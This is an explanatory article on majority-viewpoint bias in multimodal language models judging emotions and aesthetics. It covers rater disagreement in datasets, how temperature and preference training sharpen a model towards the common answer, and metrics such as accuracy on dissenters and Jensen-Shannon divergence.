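# Majority-viewpoint bias in multimodal language models and whether per-user prompting corrects it

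## Subjective judgements and the claim about majority opinion

A subjective judgement is one on which competent people can differ without any of them being mistaken, such as what emotion a photograph evokes or how beautiful it looks. People now ask for such judgements from multimodal language models, which take images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text. Takahashi, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Prompt Tuning via Recursive Utilization of Black-box Multimodal Large Language Model*, argue that these models lean towards the majority's answer and so do badly for people who respond differently. Their example is a picture of a roller coaster, which excites some viewers and frightens others.

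Suppose ten people look at the roller coaster, and six report excitement and four report fear. If a researcher keeps only the majority label, the answer most raters gave, the entry is "excitement", the same as for a picture that excited all ten. Keeping the counts, six and four, preserves the disagreement but does not show whether the four frightened viewers are also the ones who disliked the next picture. Researchers can check a prediction about a particular person only if they keep individual labels, each the answer of one identified person.

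The choice of record also changes what counts as a good model. A model that answers "excitement" scores 100% against the majority label and 60% against the ten viewers. No predictor that gives everyone the same answer can score above 60% on this picture. In general, a predictor with no information about the viewer can be right for at most the share of viewers who gave the most common answer. So even an unbiased model would give the four frightened viewers a wrong answer if it had no information about who they were.

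### How datasets handle disagreement

Much research on images and emotion uses majority labels, and dataset makers often remove disagreement before anyone trains or tests a model. For *EmoSet*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 3.3 million images by searching for 810 emotion keywords and labelled each image with the emotion behind the search that found it. Ten people then answered a yes-or-no question about each image in a smaller set, such as whether they felt excitement on seeing it. The researchers kept an image only if more than seven said yes, so they would have deleted the roller coaster, which had six. Raters also had to match the existing labels on 85% of a sample of images from an older dataset, so people with unusual reactions were less likely to become raters. The final set contains 118,102 images on which a fairly like-minded group agreed.

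A yes-or-no question can also miss a stronger emotion, since a rater who says yes to "anger" may feel fear more strongly but isn't asked about it. To measure this weakness, Chen, Furusawa and colleagues (2026), in *MultiEmo-Bench*, showed each of 10,344 images from EmoSet and the older FI dataset to 20 people and let them choose as many of eight emotions as they felt. The most popular emotion matched the original label on only 48.49% of the images, so the original label was sometimes not the majority's answer. Images originally labelled "anger" drew on average 7.24 votes for fear and 4.76 for anger.

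The 48.49% figure overstates how often the old labels are wrong, because the researchers picked about half of the images from cases where at least one of three models had rejected the label. The disagreement among raters is harder to dismiss, since more than half of them agreed on a single emotion for only 47.44% of the images.

Achlioptas, Ovsjanikov and colleagues (2022), in *Affection*, kept each rater's answers separate. At least six people looked at each of 85,007 images, named their dominant emotion and explained it in a sentence. In total, 6,283 raters gave 526,749 responses. Takahashi and colleagues drew their individual labels from this collection. Achlioptas and colleagues still stress how much the raters' reactions had in common. For example, a shark frightens far more people than a sleeping dog does.

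### Evoked emotion and the usual answer formats

Evoked emotion is what a viewer feels on seeing an image, as opposed to the emotion shown in it. A photograph of a furious politician shows anger but may evoke amusement. The distinction matters here because evoked emotion depends on the viewer, while the question of which emotion is shown has something close to a correct answer. Chen and colleagues told their raters to report their own feelings, not those of the person in the picture. *AICA-Bench* (She, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on shown and evoked emotion as separate tasks, although it too excludes images that its annotators found emotionally ambiguous.

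In practice, models may not distinguish between the two. She and colleagues covered the faces in a set of test images, keeping only pictures whose emotion a person could still infer from the scene or the action, and the models' F1 score (a measure of how well they classify) fell by 11.1%. A model that bases its answer on the face is identifying the shown emotion, whatever the prompt asked. Prompts can also fail to distinguish between the two. For example, Takahashi and colleagues arrived at a prompt that asks for the emotion "most evident in this image", which could mean either.

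The most common answer format is a choice among eight emotions that the psychologist Joseph Mikels and colleagues used in 2005: amusement, awe, contentment, excitement, anger, disgust, fear and sadness. Researchers usually count the first four as positive and the rest as negative. Achlioptas and colleagues added a ninth option, "something else", which their raters chose 7.6% of the time. In *Customizing Visual Emotion Evaluation for MLLMs*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that eight categories are too coarse and that accepting only one correct answer counts other plausible responses as errors. They instead have models judge whether a statement about an image is true, and some of the statements are about how a particular kind of viewer would feel.

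Psychologists also use scales, such as valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. *Postural Responses in Trauma-Experienced Individuals* describes a standard set of 900 images rated on both, each on a seven-point scale. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) compared models with ratings of this kind. One collection used nine-point scales and 60 raters per image, and another used seven-point scales and about 40 raters. Aesthetic judgements are often ratings from 1 to 5.

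When people rate something on a scale, the natural summary is the average, which can mislead more than a majority label does. If five people rate a photograph's beauty at 1 and five rate it at 5, the average is 3, a rating nobody gave. "Answering as most people would" therefore means picking the most common label when the answers are categories, but on a scale it usually means answering near the mean, even if nobody gave a rating close to it.

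### Asking a model for a judgement

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a short piece of text, from the tokens before it. A multimodal language model typically also converts an image into a series of vectors and processes them alongside the text. To get a judgement, someone gives the model an image and a prompt, the text that sets the task. One prompt from Takahashi and colleagues is "Given the image, identify the primary emotion it evokes", followed by the eight Mikels emotions. The model answers with one of these words, or occasionally with a word not on the list, such as "happy", which the researchers count as an error.

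It helps to write this down. Let $x$ be the image, $p$ the prompt, $y$ a possible answer and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. The model assigns each answer a probability

$$P_\theta(y \mid x, p).$$

This expression has no term for the viewer, so two people who submit the same image with the same prompt get the same probabilities, however different they are. Making the model judge as one of them would requires changing either $\theta$ or $p$.

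Fine-tuning changes $\theta$ by training the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour. Per-user prompting leaves the model fixed and changes $p$. The new prompt might describe the user, include pictures the user has already judged along with the user's answers, or use wording that an automatic search has found to work well for that user. Takahashi and colleagues prefer prompts for practical reasons. Fine-tuning a large model takes heavy computation and more examples than one person is likely to provide, and the companies behind models such as GPT-4o and Gemini do not give outsiders access to the parameters. Prompting requires no training or access to the parameters, and a person can read the prompt.

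How much this matters depends on the use. Takahashi and colleagues list advertising, image search, product recommendation, education and mental health. An advertiser with one poster for a whole city may want the majority's reaction, but someone searching for a calming picture wants one that will calm them. Recommendation is also meant to be personal. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), a language model infers a user's likely traits from their web browsing to choose content.

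Researchers also use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. The text-only experiments in *Persona-E²* (2026) test whether models with a personality profile in the prompt can reproduce people's emotional responses to news, social media posts and life experiences. In this use, a preference for the common answer would hide disagreement. For example, if every simulated respondent gave the most likely answer, a public split 60 to 40 would appear unanimous.

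### The claim and its citations

Takahashi and colleagues claim that multimodal language models favour majority viewpoints and familiar patterns because the models learn from "large and diverse datasets containing general opinions". The claim appears in nearly the same words in their abstract and their review of earlier work, and a close variant appears in the introduction. Each time, they use it as a premise. Their experiment tests a remedy, an automatic search for the prompt that best reproduces each of 15 people's answers. It does not vary the training data or examine what opinions the data contain, so it cannot show that the data cause the bias.

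For support, the introduction cites three earlier works, all on models that handle only text. None of them studied taste or emotional response.

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, studied stereotypes by having GPT-2 and an older Google model continue phrases such as "The woman worked as" for groups defined by gender, race and sexual orientation. They scored how favourably each continuation presented the group. GPT-2 produced more negative text about Black people than about White people, and about gay people than about straight people. The study examined how a model writes about a group, but not whose answer it gives when people disagree about a picture. Both effects could come from regularities in the training text.

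*Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) has an even weaker connection to the claim. The researchers gave language models abstract puzzles written as strings of symbols, each with a few examples of a transformation and a new case to complete. The best model solved 85 of 800 puzzles, and still solved about 44 when the digits were replaced with tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. Familiar symbols evidently helped, which is perhaps why the paper was cited. But Mirchandani and colleagues emphasise that the models could pick up an unfamiliar pattern from a handful of examples in the prompt, which should encourage anyone who hopes to teach a model one person's taste by example.

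*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is the closest of the three. The researchers invented 1,000 people, wrote contradictory biographies of them in different styles, fine-tuned models on the texts and checked which version each model assigned a higher probability. A seven-billion-parameter model assigned a higher probability to the newspaper-style version than to the novel-style version in 63.9% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

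To find out why, Li and colleagues invented two groups of newspapers. For some of the invented people, extra biographies in a neutral style supported one group's version more often than the other's. For the rest, the data contained exactly one biography from each group. On this second set of people, the model showed almost no preference when the extra support was even, but when it was uneven, the model favored the group that had agreed with most of the other data. With a nine-to-one ratio, the researchers could reverse the model's preference for the style of newspapers over that of novels.

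This is evidence that agreement with the bulk of the data shapes what a model learns, but it does not establish the claim about viewers. In the untouched cases, one biography contradicted one other, so there was no majority and the model had to rely on what it had learned about which source to trust. Birthplaces also have correct answers, so a source that keeps contradicting the others is probably unreliable. Disagreeing with other viewers about roller coasters doesn't make a viewer unreliable. Li and colleagues also caution that their invented data may not represent real data, and that they did not run the causal test on pretraining, the initial training on large corpora, which is the stage the claim is about.

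### Three questions inside the claim

The claim combines three questions that need different evidence: whether models have a majority-viewpoint bias, what causes it, and whether a prompt can overcome it.

Majority-viewpoint bias is a model's tendency to give the most common answer more often than people do, or to give it for a user known to differ. For the roller coaster, which excites six people in ten, a model would show the first form by answering "excitement" every time, and the second by giving that answer for a user whose prompt mentions a terror of heights. Low accuracy for unusual people doesn't establish either form, as the example of the ten viewers showed, and neither does a lopsided set of answers. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), which tests models on emotional responses that differ between cultures, found that they over-predicted surprise and amusement on the items with images and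 under-predicted contentment. Yet Chen and colleagues found that contentment is the leading emotion for 59% of the images in one well-known collection and 75% in another. The comparison is loose because the studies used different images, but it suggests that models may sometimes favour the vivid answer over the common one.

Wu and colleagues come closer to testing the second form of the bias, and found that models were relatively weak at judging how a described viewer would respond. Their reference answers are limited, however, because language models proposed the viewers and their feelings, and a statement counted as correct when at least four of five human checkers agreed with it. The test therefore measures whether a model can predict what people expect such a viewer to feel. Testing whether it can predict what an actual viewer felt would require labels from individual viewers.

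If the bias exists, training on general opinion is one of several possible causes. Developers also train models on human ratings of their answers, and the software that runs a model can be set to pick the most likely word every time. Either could push a model towards the most common answer, even if the original training data did not.

Per-user prompting can work even if the explanation for the problem is wrong, so whether it works is partly a separate question. However, a new prompt may raise accuracy for a user simply because it states the task more clearly, in which case it would help everyone else just as much and the gain would not come from personalization. How much personalization can help also depends on how much of the variation in people's answers comes from the person and how much from the picture. The possible gain is likely to be small for the shark and considerable for the roller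 coaster.

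## Why models favour the common answer

Suppose a photograph of a storm at sea evokes awe in 70% of viewers and fear in the other 30%, and a model always answers "awe". Several mechanisms could explain this, one of which is not a fault.

### Guessing about a stranger

As with the roller coaster, the most common answer, here "awe", is the best single guess if the model has no information about the viewer. Let $q$ be the probability that the model says awe. It is then right with probability

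$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,$$

which rises with $q$ all the way to 1. Always saying awe is right for 70% of viewers. Answering in the human proportions, with $q = 0.7$, is right for only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$, because whenever the model says "fear" it is wrong for seven viewers in ten.

A model can therefore show the first form of majority-viewpoint bias, giving the common answer more often than people do, and still guess as accurately as possible. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the model is used for. Always answering "awe" would hide the disagreement in a simulated survey, but it is the best way to guess any one respondent's answer.

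On a rating scale, the best guess depends on how the researcher measures error. If half of a photograph's viewers rate it 1 and the other half rate it 5, a guess of 3 has an average squared error of 4, while a guess of 1 or 5 has an average of 8. A predictor scored by squared error should therefore guess 3.

Information about the user should change the answer only if it is strong enough to make another answer more likely. Suppose the prompt mentions that the user is afraid of deep water, and that this trait is twice as common among the viewers who felt fear as among those who felt awe. The odds of fear to awe rise from 3:7 to 6:7, so the probability of fear is 46% and "awe" is still the better guess. If the trait is three times as common, the odds become 9:7, the probability rises to 56%, and the answer should switch. A model that still answers "awe" after a weak hint may therefore be right,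 which makes the second form of the bias harder to diagnose.

### From proportions to a single answer

Pretraining gives a model no obvious reason to exaggerate a majority. Developers train it to minimize cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If 70% of the relevant texts continue with "awe" and 30% with "fear", the loss is

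$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q = 0.7$, where the loss is about 0.61. A model that put 99% on awe would have a loss of about 1.39, because each unexpected "fear" adds a large penalty. For any set of proportions, the loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the one in the data, as Jo (2026) points out in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*.

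Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) that next-token prediction itself favours likely continuations and smooths over outliers. As a description of the training objective, this is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. A real model may still blur rare cases into common ones, because it has limited capacity and is trained on few examples of the rare ones. But a simpler possible source of the exaggeration is the step that turns probabilities into an answer.

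Software that runs a model can pick the likeliest token every time, which turns 70% into 100%. Or it can draw at random from the probabilities after adjusting them with a setting called temperature, $T$:

$$P_T(y) = \frac{P(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ the proportions stay at 70 and 30. At $T = 0.5$ the exponent is 2, so awe gets $0.49/(0.49 + 0.09)$, about 84%, and fear about 16%. At $T = 0.2$ awe gets nearly 99%, and its share approaches 100% as $T$ approaches zero.

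Raising the temperature above 1 flattens the distribution but keeps the answers in the same order, so awe stays ahead of fear. Jo measured the effect of temperature on questions from American political surveys, using a small Llama model and a distance that is zero when the model's answers match the public's. The average distance was 0.22 with the model's own probabilities and 0.17 with the best single temperature for all questions. Fine-tuning on the public's answers reduced it to 0.13 on questions not used in training. Excess confidence therefore accounted for part of the mismatch, but adjusting it with a single temperature left much of the mismatch in place.

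Users cannot always control these settings. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested 105 models, including releases from autumn 2026, with prompts such as "Name a tree" in 96 categories. Parikh requested a temperature of zero, but 47 of the 105 services appeared to ignore it. Many services also turn on reasoning before answering by default. Of the 25 models whose reasoning Parikh could turn off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Some of what looks like a model's preference may therefore come from how a company serves it.

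A model can also fail to use proportions given in its prompt. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe experiments in which the prompt stated that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The models could repeat the figure when asked, but their probabilities of answering "heads" or "tails" did not match it. Similarly, a model might report that 30% of viewers find the storm frightening, yet almost never give "fear" as its own answer.

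### Whose reactions are in the data

A model that faithfully reproduces its training data also reproduces any imbalance in whose views were recorded. Sourati and colleagues argue that training text over-represents English-speaking, wealthier and Global North populations. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that the problem starts with gaps in what people record, and that models then amplify whatever dominates the record.

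Text about pictures probably underrepresents some viewers. The person who captions a storm photograph often took it or wants to sell it. Commenters chose to look at storm photographs and felt strongly enough to write something. Viewers who find storms frightening may write neither captions nor comments. If nine comments in ten express awe, a model that learns the proportions exactly will express awe 90% of the time, even before later training makes the common answer more likely. This example is conjecture, but it shows that the majority view in the data need not be the majority view among viewers.

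Training on majority labels causes this bias more directly. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on prompts paired with good answers, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. Suppose a developer builds these pairs from a thousand storm photographs, and 70% of viewers answer "awe" to each one while 30% answer "fear". If each photograph is labelled with one randomly chosen viewer's answer, about 700 labels will be "awe" and 300 "fear", and cross-entropy training will teach the model those proportions. If each is labelled with the majority answer instead, all thousand labels will be "awe", and the same training will teach the model to answer "awe" every time.

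Takahashi and colleagues' explanation, that models absorb the general opinions in large datasets, could apply to either route. Its simplest version, that a model repeats whatever is most frequent, fits Parikh's data poorly. The models' top answer was the most frequent of the candidate words in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato" is more frequent in ordinary text than "carrot", yet "carrot" made up 92% of the answers to "Name a vegetable". If the models had picked words in proportion to their frequency, their top answers would have averaged a 12% share, but the actual average was 63%.

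Parikh's result counts against raw word frequency as the explanation, but not against the idea that models learn which answer is typical in context. A word can be common overall without being a common answer to a particular question. People may often write "potato" in recipes but still think of a carrot when they need an example of a vegetable.

### What raters reward

Most developers add a further stage, preference training. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. To stop it from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage. The quantity to maximize is

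$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model.

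Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the raters themselves push models towards common answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters therefore prefer typical text even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias. In the storm example, a rater comparing two descriptions of the photograph may choose the one that mentions awe because it reads as expected, whatever the rater felt.

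They model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $\epsilon$ is noise and $\alpha$ measures the taste for typical text. The reference model's probability serves as the measure of typicality, since a model trained on vast amounts of text gives familiar wording a high probability.

The effect on the trained model follows in two steps. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, gives $\log\pi^* = \log\pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta + \text{constant}$, or

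$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Substituting the reward turns the typicality term into $\exp\big((\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$, which is $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. The noise term is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels, leaving

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

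Awe and fear are equally legitimate reactions to the storm, so $r_{\text{true}}$ is the same for both and the last factor also cancels. The remaining expression has the same form as the temperature formula, with $1+\alpha/\beta$ in place of $1/T$. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, and a 70/30 split in the reference model becomes 84/16, as it would at a temperature of 0.5. But this sharpening is in the model's parameters, so it remains even when the software samples at a temperature of 1.

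To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer that a base model (one that has had only pretraining) found more probable tended to have the higher helpfulness rating, and $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent would be 6.7 and awe would reach 99.7%.

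That last figure is only an illustration. The researchers fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token in full replies, and on a scale of helpfulness ratings, so its value does not transfer directly to a one-word answer. Some of the estimated preference for typical text could also be a preference for clarity, because one of two equally correct answers can be clearer, and clear writing is often more predictable.

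Preference training can favour the majority even if raters have no taste for common answers as such. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) consider raters who disagree. If 70% prefer "awe" and 30% prefer "fear", the standard reward model gives "awe" a higher reward, by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. With $\beta = 0.1$, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of "awe" by $(7/3)^{1/\beta} = (7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800. A model that started out answering "awe" 70% of the time and "fear" 30% of the time would end up saying "fear" about once in 11,000 answers. Developers often stop training before the optimum, but Slocum and colleagues report that they typically use values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so this example is at the mild end of that range.

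Slocum and colleagues also note that the sharpening removes errors, much as a majority vote does, when raters disagree because some of them were careless. This benefit does not extend to subjective judgements, because the 30% who felt fear made no error.

### Does the penalty cause the collapse?

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on its few likeliest answers, and researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty causes it. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the penalty. So do Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), who showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the penalty distorts a model's outputs even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that under common settings the optimal solution to the whole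 objective is itself collapsed, so a better training algorithm would only reach collapse more reliably.

By contrast, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing expected reward and treats a KL penalty as a way to counteract it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero.

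These papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because they rest on the same formula. With no penalty, the model would say awe 100% of the time if awe's reward were even slightly higher. With a very strong penalty, it would stay at the reference model's 70/30 split. The penalty therefore limits the collapse, but not enough at the usual strengths. The proof that the minority answer's probability stays above zero is correct, but one answer in 11,000 meets that condition and still leaves the frightened viewers almost unrepresented.

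GX-Chen and colleagues show that if two answers earn equal rewards, training leaves their ratio where the reference model had it, whatever the value of $\beta$. For subjective judgements, this means that a reward that scored awe and fear equally would preserve a 70/30 split between them, but it would also preserve a 95/5 split if an earlier stage had already produced one. To bring the model's answers closer to the raters' own proportions, Slocum and colleagues split the penalty in two, so that developers can reward variety separately from closeness to the reference model.

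### Where in training the variety goes

Several studies have tried to find which training stage makes a model's answers less varied by testing open models whose developers published a copy after each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested three versions of Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 15 text tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

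| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, where its training answers came from two other models. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model, regained some variety from a broader mix of answers, and then lost much of it in DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data, as well as the method, determine where the loss occurs. On prompts about contested values, the closest of their tasks to subjective judgement, Think lost 78% of its variety.

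RL-Zero kept nearly all of its output diversity, but its rewards did not come from people comparing answers, so the result is weak evidence about the mechanisms in the previous sections.

Other work disagrees about which training stage pushes models towards the common answer. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO destroyed it. Parikh found the opposite in three open training pipelines, where supervised fine-tuning moved models furthest towards the answers that other models give. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, the share of answers matching the common choice rose from 23% to 54% during supervised fine-tuning and barely changed afterwards. Part of the rise occurred because base models often do not answer the question at all.

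Parikh compared the probabilities that each base model gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance, and supervised fine-tuning did not raise that share. This suggests that pretraining largely determines which answer a model favours, while later training determines how strongly the model favours it.

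Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, reach a similar conclusion by experiment. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the test topics. Asked for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt and language, the model favoured one image for each, although the fine-tuning data contained none of those images. They then added a single example that described time as a sandwich. The model ignored it and called time a river in 48% of its answers. When they instead added an example with the favourite image for each topic, that image's share of answers rose to between 48% and 92%.

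Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their results limit this claim, because the model learned the sandwich after five to seven repetitions, and a dataset of majority labels repeats the majority answer thousands of times. Parikh also found a preference that seems to appear with fine-tuning. When asked to pick any word, the larger Olmo base model never said "serendipity" in 199 attempts, while the fine-tuned version said it in 27 of 198, more than any other word.

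The amount of later training also matters. Two DeepSeek models descend from the same base, but one gave eight identical answers in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories and the other did so in 7. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that instruction tuning makes models better at predicting what people agree on and worse at representing their disagreements, as one would expect if training made the most likely answer even more likely.

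Together, these studies make it unlikely that a single training stage is responsible. However, the companies behind the most widely used models do not publish copies from each stage, so the findings extend to those models only by analogy. The experiments on training stages also used only text. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that in four of five model families, stories prompted by images repeated characters' names less than stories prompted by text. A photograph may give a model something specific to respond to, but a result about characters' names is weak evidence about a viewer's fear.

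Models usually retain the minority answer, so a prompt may be able to draw it out. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses with their probabilities instead of one, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing. For the storm, such a prompt might return "awe, 0.7; fear, 0.3", but it would not identify which viewers feel fear. Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic about fixes at the time of use, but they tested only one, which was switching off the model's reasoning.

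Asking models for something different can also lead to a new common answer. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan made up 78% of the replies. A prompt that describes an unusual viewer may likewise produce the typical idea of such a viewer.

### Explanations that do not involve a majority of viewers

A model that always says "awe" may see the picture badly. If it cannot tell a dangerous sea from a pleasant one, its best guess is whatever seascapes usually evoke, which could be contentment. It would then be favouring the most common label in a collection, and its answer would be wrong even for most people looking at this storm. When She and colleagues covered the faces, some models did worse, which shows how an answer can depend on one cue while the rest of the picture goes unused. Pictures whose majority reaction is rare overall can separate the two explanations,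 because only a model that follows the majority of each picture's viewers will get them right.

The format of the question can have a similar effect. In the usual order of the Mikels emotions, awe comes second and fear seventh, so a model that leans towards early options will choose awe more often for reasons unrelated to storms. If the options are lettered, the model may also favour a particular letter. Changing the order of the options would expose either bias. Even without a list, small changes in wording can change the answers a great deal. "Diamond" was 30% of the answers when Parikh asked for a gemstone and 88% when the prompt asked for a precious stone, although the second figure comes from a smaller group of models.

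Finally, the raters in preference training may not resemble the public. Suppose that 70% of the public feels "awe" and the reference model reflects this, but only 40% of the raters prefer "awe". With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of awe to fear become $(7/3)\times(0.4/0.6)^{10}$, or about 0.04, and the trained model outputs "fear" 96% of the time. This is the majority view among the raters but a minority view among the public. A model that agrees with one demographic group can therefore appear to favour either the majority view or a minority view, depending on whether that group is typical of the public.

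## How to check whether a model follows the majority

Researchers can check for majority-viewpoint bias by comparing a model's answers with those of real people who looked at the same pictures. The most common score, accuracy against the majority label, cannot detect this bias and is higher for models that have it.

### Collecting the answers

The researcher first collects individual labels for each picture and stores each answer with a code for the person who gave it. Ideally, the same people judge every picture, so that the researcher can see each person's habits, and some of them judge a few pictures twice. The repeats are needed to estimate the noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach given that people sometimes change their answers.

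The model should get the same question as the people it is compared with. If it is instead asked what most viewers would feel, the majority's answer is correct, so giving that answer cannot reveal a bias towards the majority.

A single answer per picture cannot show whether a model always answers "awe" or does so only 60% of the time. One remedy is to ask the question many times, in a new conversation each time. Ten repeats can easily miss a minority answer. A model that gives it 10% of the time has a 35% chance of never giving it in ten tries ($0.9^{10}$), but only a 0.5% chance in fifty.

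A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can read them directly. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, offered models three lettered options and measured the probability of each letter being the next token. They shuffled which letter stood for which answer to guard against a preference for particular letters.

A third method is to ask the model to estimate the percentages. This tests what the model can report about a group, which may differ from how it answers when asked for a judgement, as Hu and colleagues found with coin tosses. In the text-only experiments of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model whose target was a 70/30 split gave the more common answer in all 200 calls.

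In the same experiments, the model also answered survey questions as a described person. In 57 of 100 combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls. A real person would probably give the same answer most of the time too, but this consistency becomes a problem when the description stands for a group whose members disagree, such as women over 60.

### The measures on a small example

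Suppose five people name the emotion that each of four pictures evokes in them.

| Picture | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Emi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roller coaster | excitement | excitement | excitement | fear | fear |
| Storm | awe | awe | awe | awe | fear |
| Spider | awe | fear | fear | fear | fear |
| Lake | contentment | contentment | contentment | contentment | contentment |

The majority labels are excitement, awe, fear and contentment. Four of the 20 individual labels differ from them: Dev's and Emi's for the roller coaster, Emi's for the storm and Ana's for the spider. A dissenter here is anyone who disagreed with the majority about a given picture, so Ana is a dissenter for the spider but part of the majority for the other pictures.

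Suppose three models have no information about the viewer. Model A always gives the majority's answer. Model B answers in the same proportions as the five people, so for the roller coaster it gives "excitement" 60% of the time and "fear" 40%. Model C gives the minority's answer whenever there is one.

For one picture, let $h(y)$ be the share of people who gave the answer $y$, $m(y)$ the share of the model's answers that were $y$, and $y^*$ the majority label. The model's accuracy against the majority label is $m(y^*)$. Its accuracy against individuals is

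$$\sum_y h(y)\,m(y),$$

and its accuracy on dissenters alone is

$$\frac{\sum_{y\neq y^*} h(y)\,m(y)}{1-h(y^*)}.$$

For the roller coaster, Model B scores 60% against the majority label, $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ against each person's own label, and 40% against the dissenters' labels. For the whole set, the first score is an average over pictures, the second over all 20 labels, and the third over the four dissenting labels.

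Entropy measures how spread out a set of answers is:

$$H(m) = -\sum_y m(y)\log_2 m(y).$$

Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same answer and one bit if it splits its answers evenly between two options. The people's answers about the roller coaster have an entropy of 0.97 bits. Some researchers divide entropy by its highest possible value so that the result runs from 0 to 1.

Entropy ignores which answers the model gives, so a comparison with people also needs a distance. Total variation distance is

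$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |h(y)-m(y)|,$$

the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the people's proportions. For Model A and the roller coaster it is 0.4, because four answers in ten would have to switch from excitement to fear.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, $a = (h+m)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS} = H(a) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(h) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(m).$$

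For Model A and the roller coaster, the average distribution is 80% excitement and 20% fear, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Subtracting half the people's entropy (0.97 bits) and half the model's (zero) leaves 0.24 bits, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Its square root, 0.49, is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Researchers abbreviate both as JSD, so figures from two papers may not be comparable.

| Measure over all four pictures | Model A (majority) | Model B (proportions) | Model C (minority) |
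|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 100% | 80% | 25% |
| Accuracy against individuals | 80% | 72% | 45% |
| Accuracy on dissenters | 0% | 30% | 100% |
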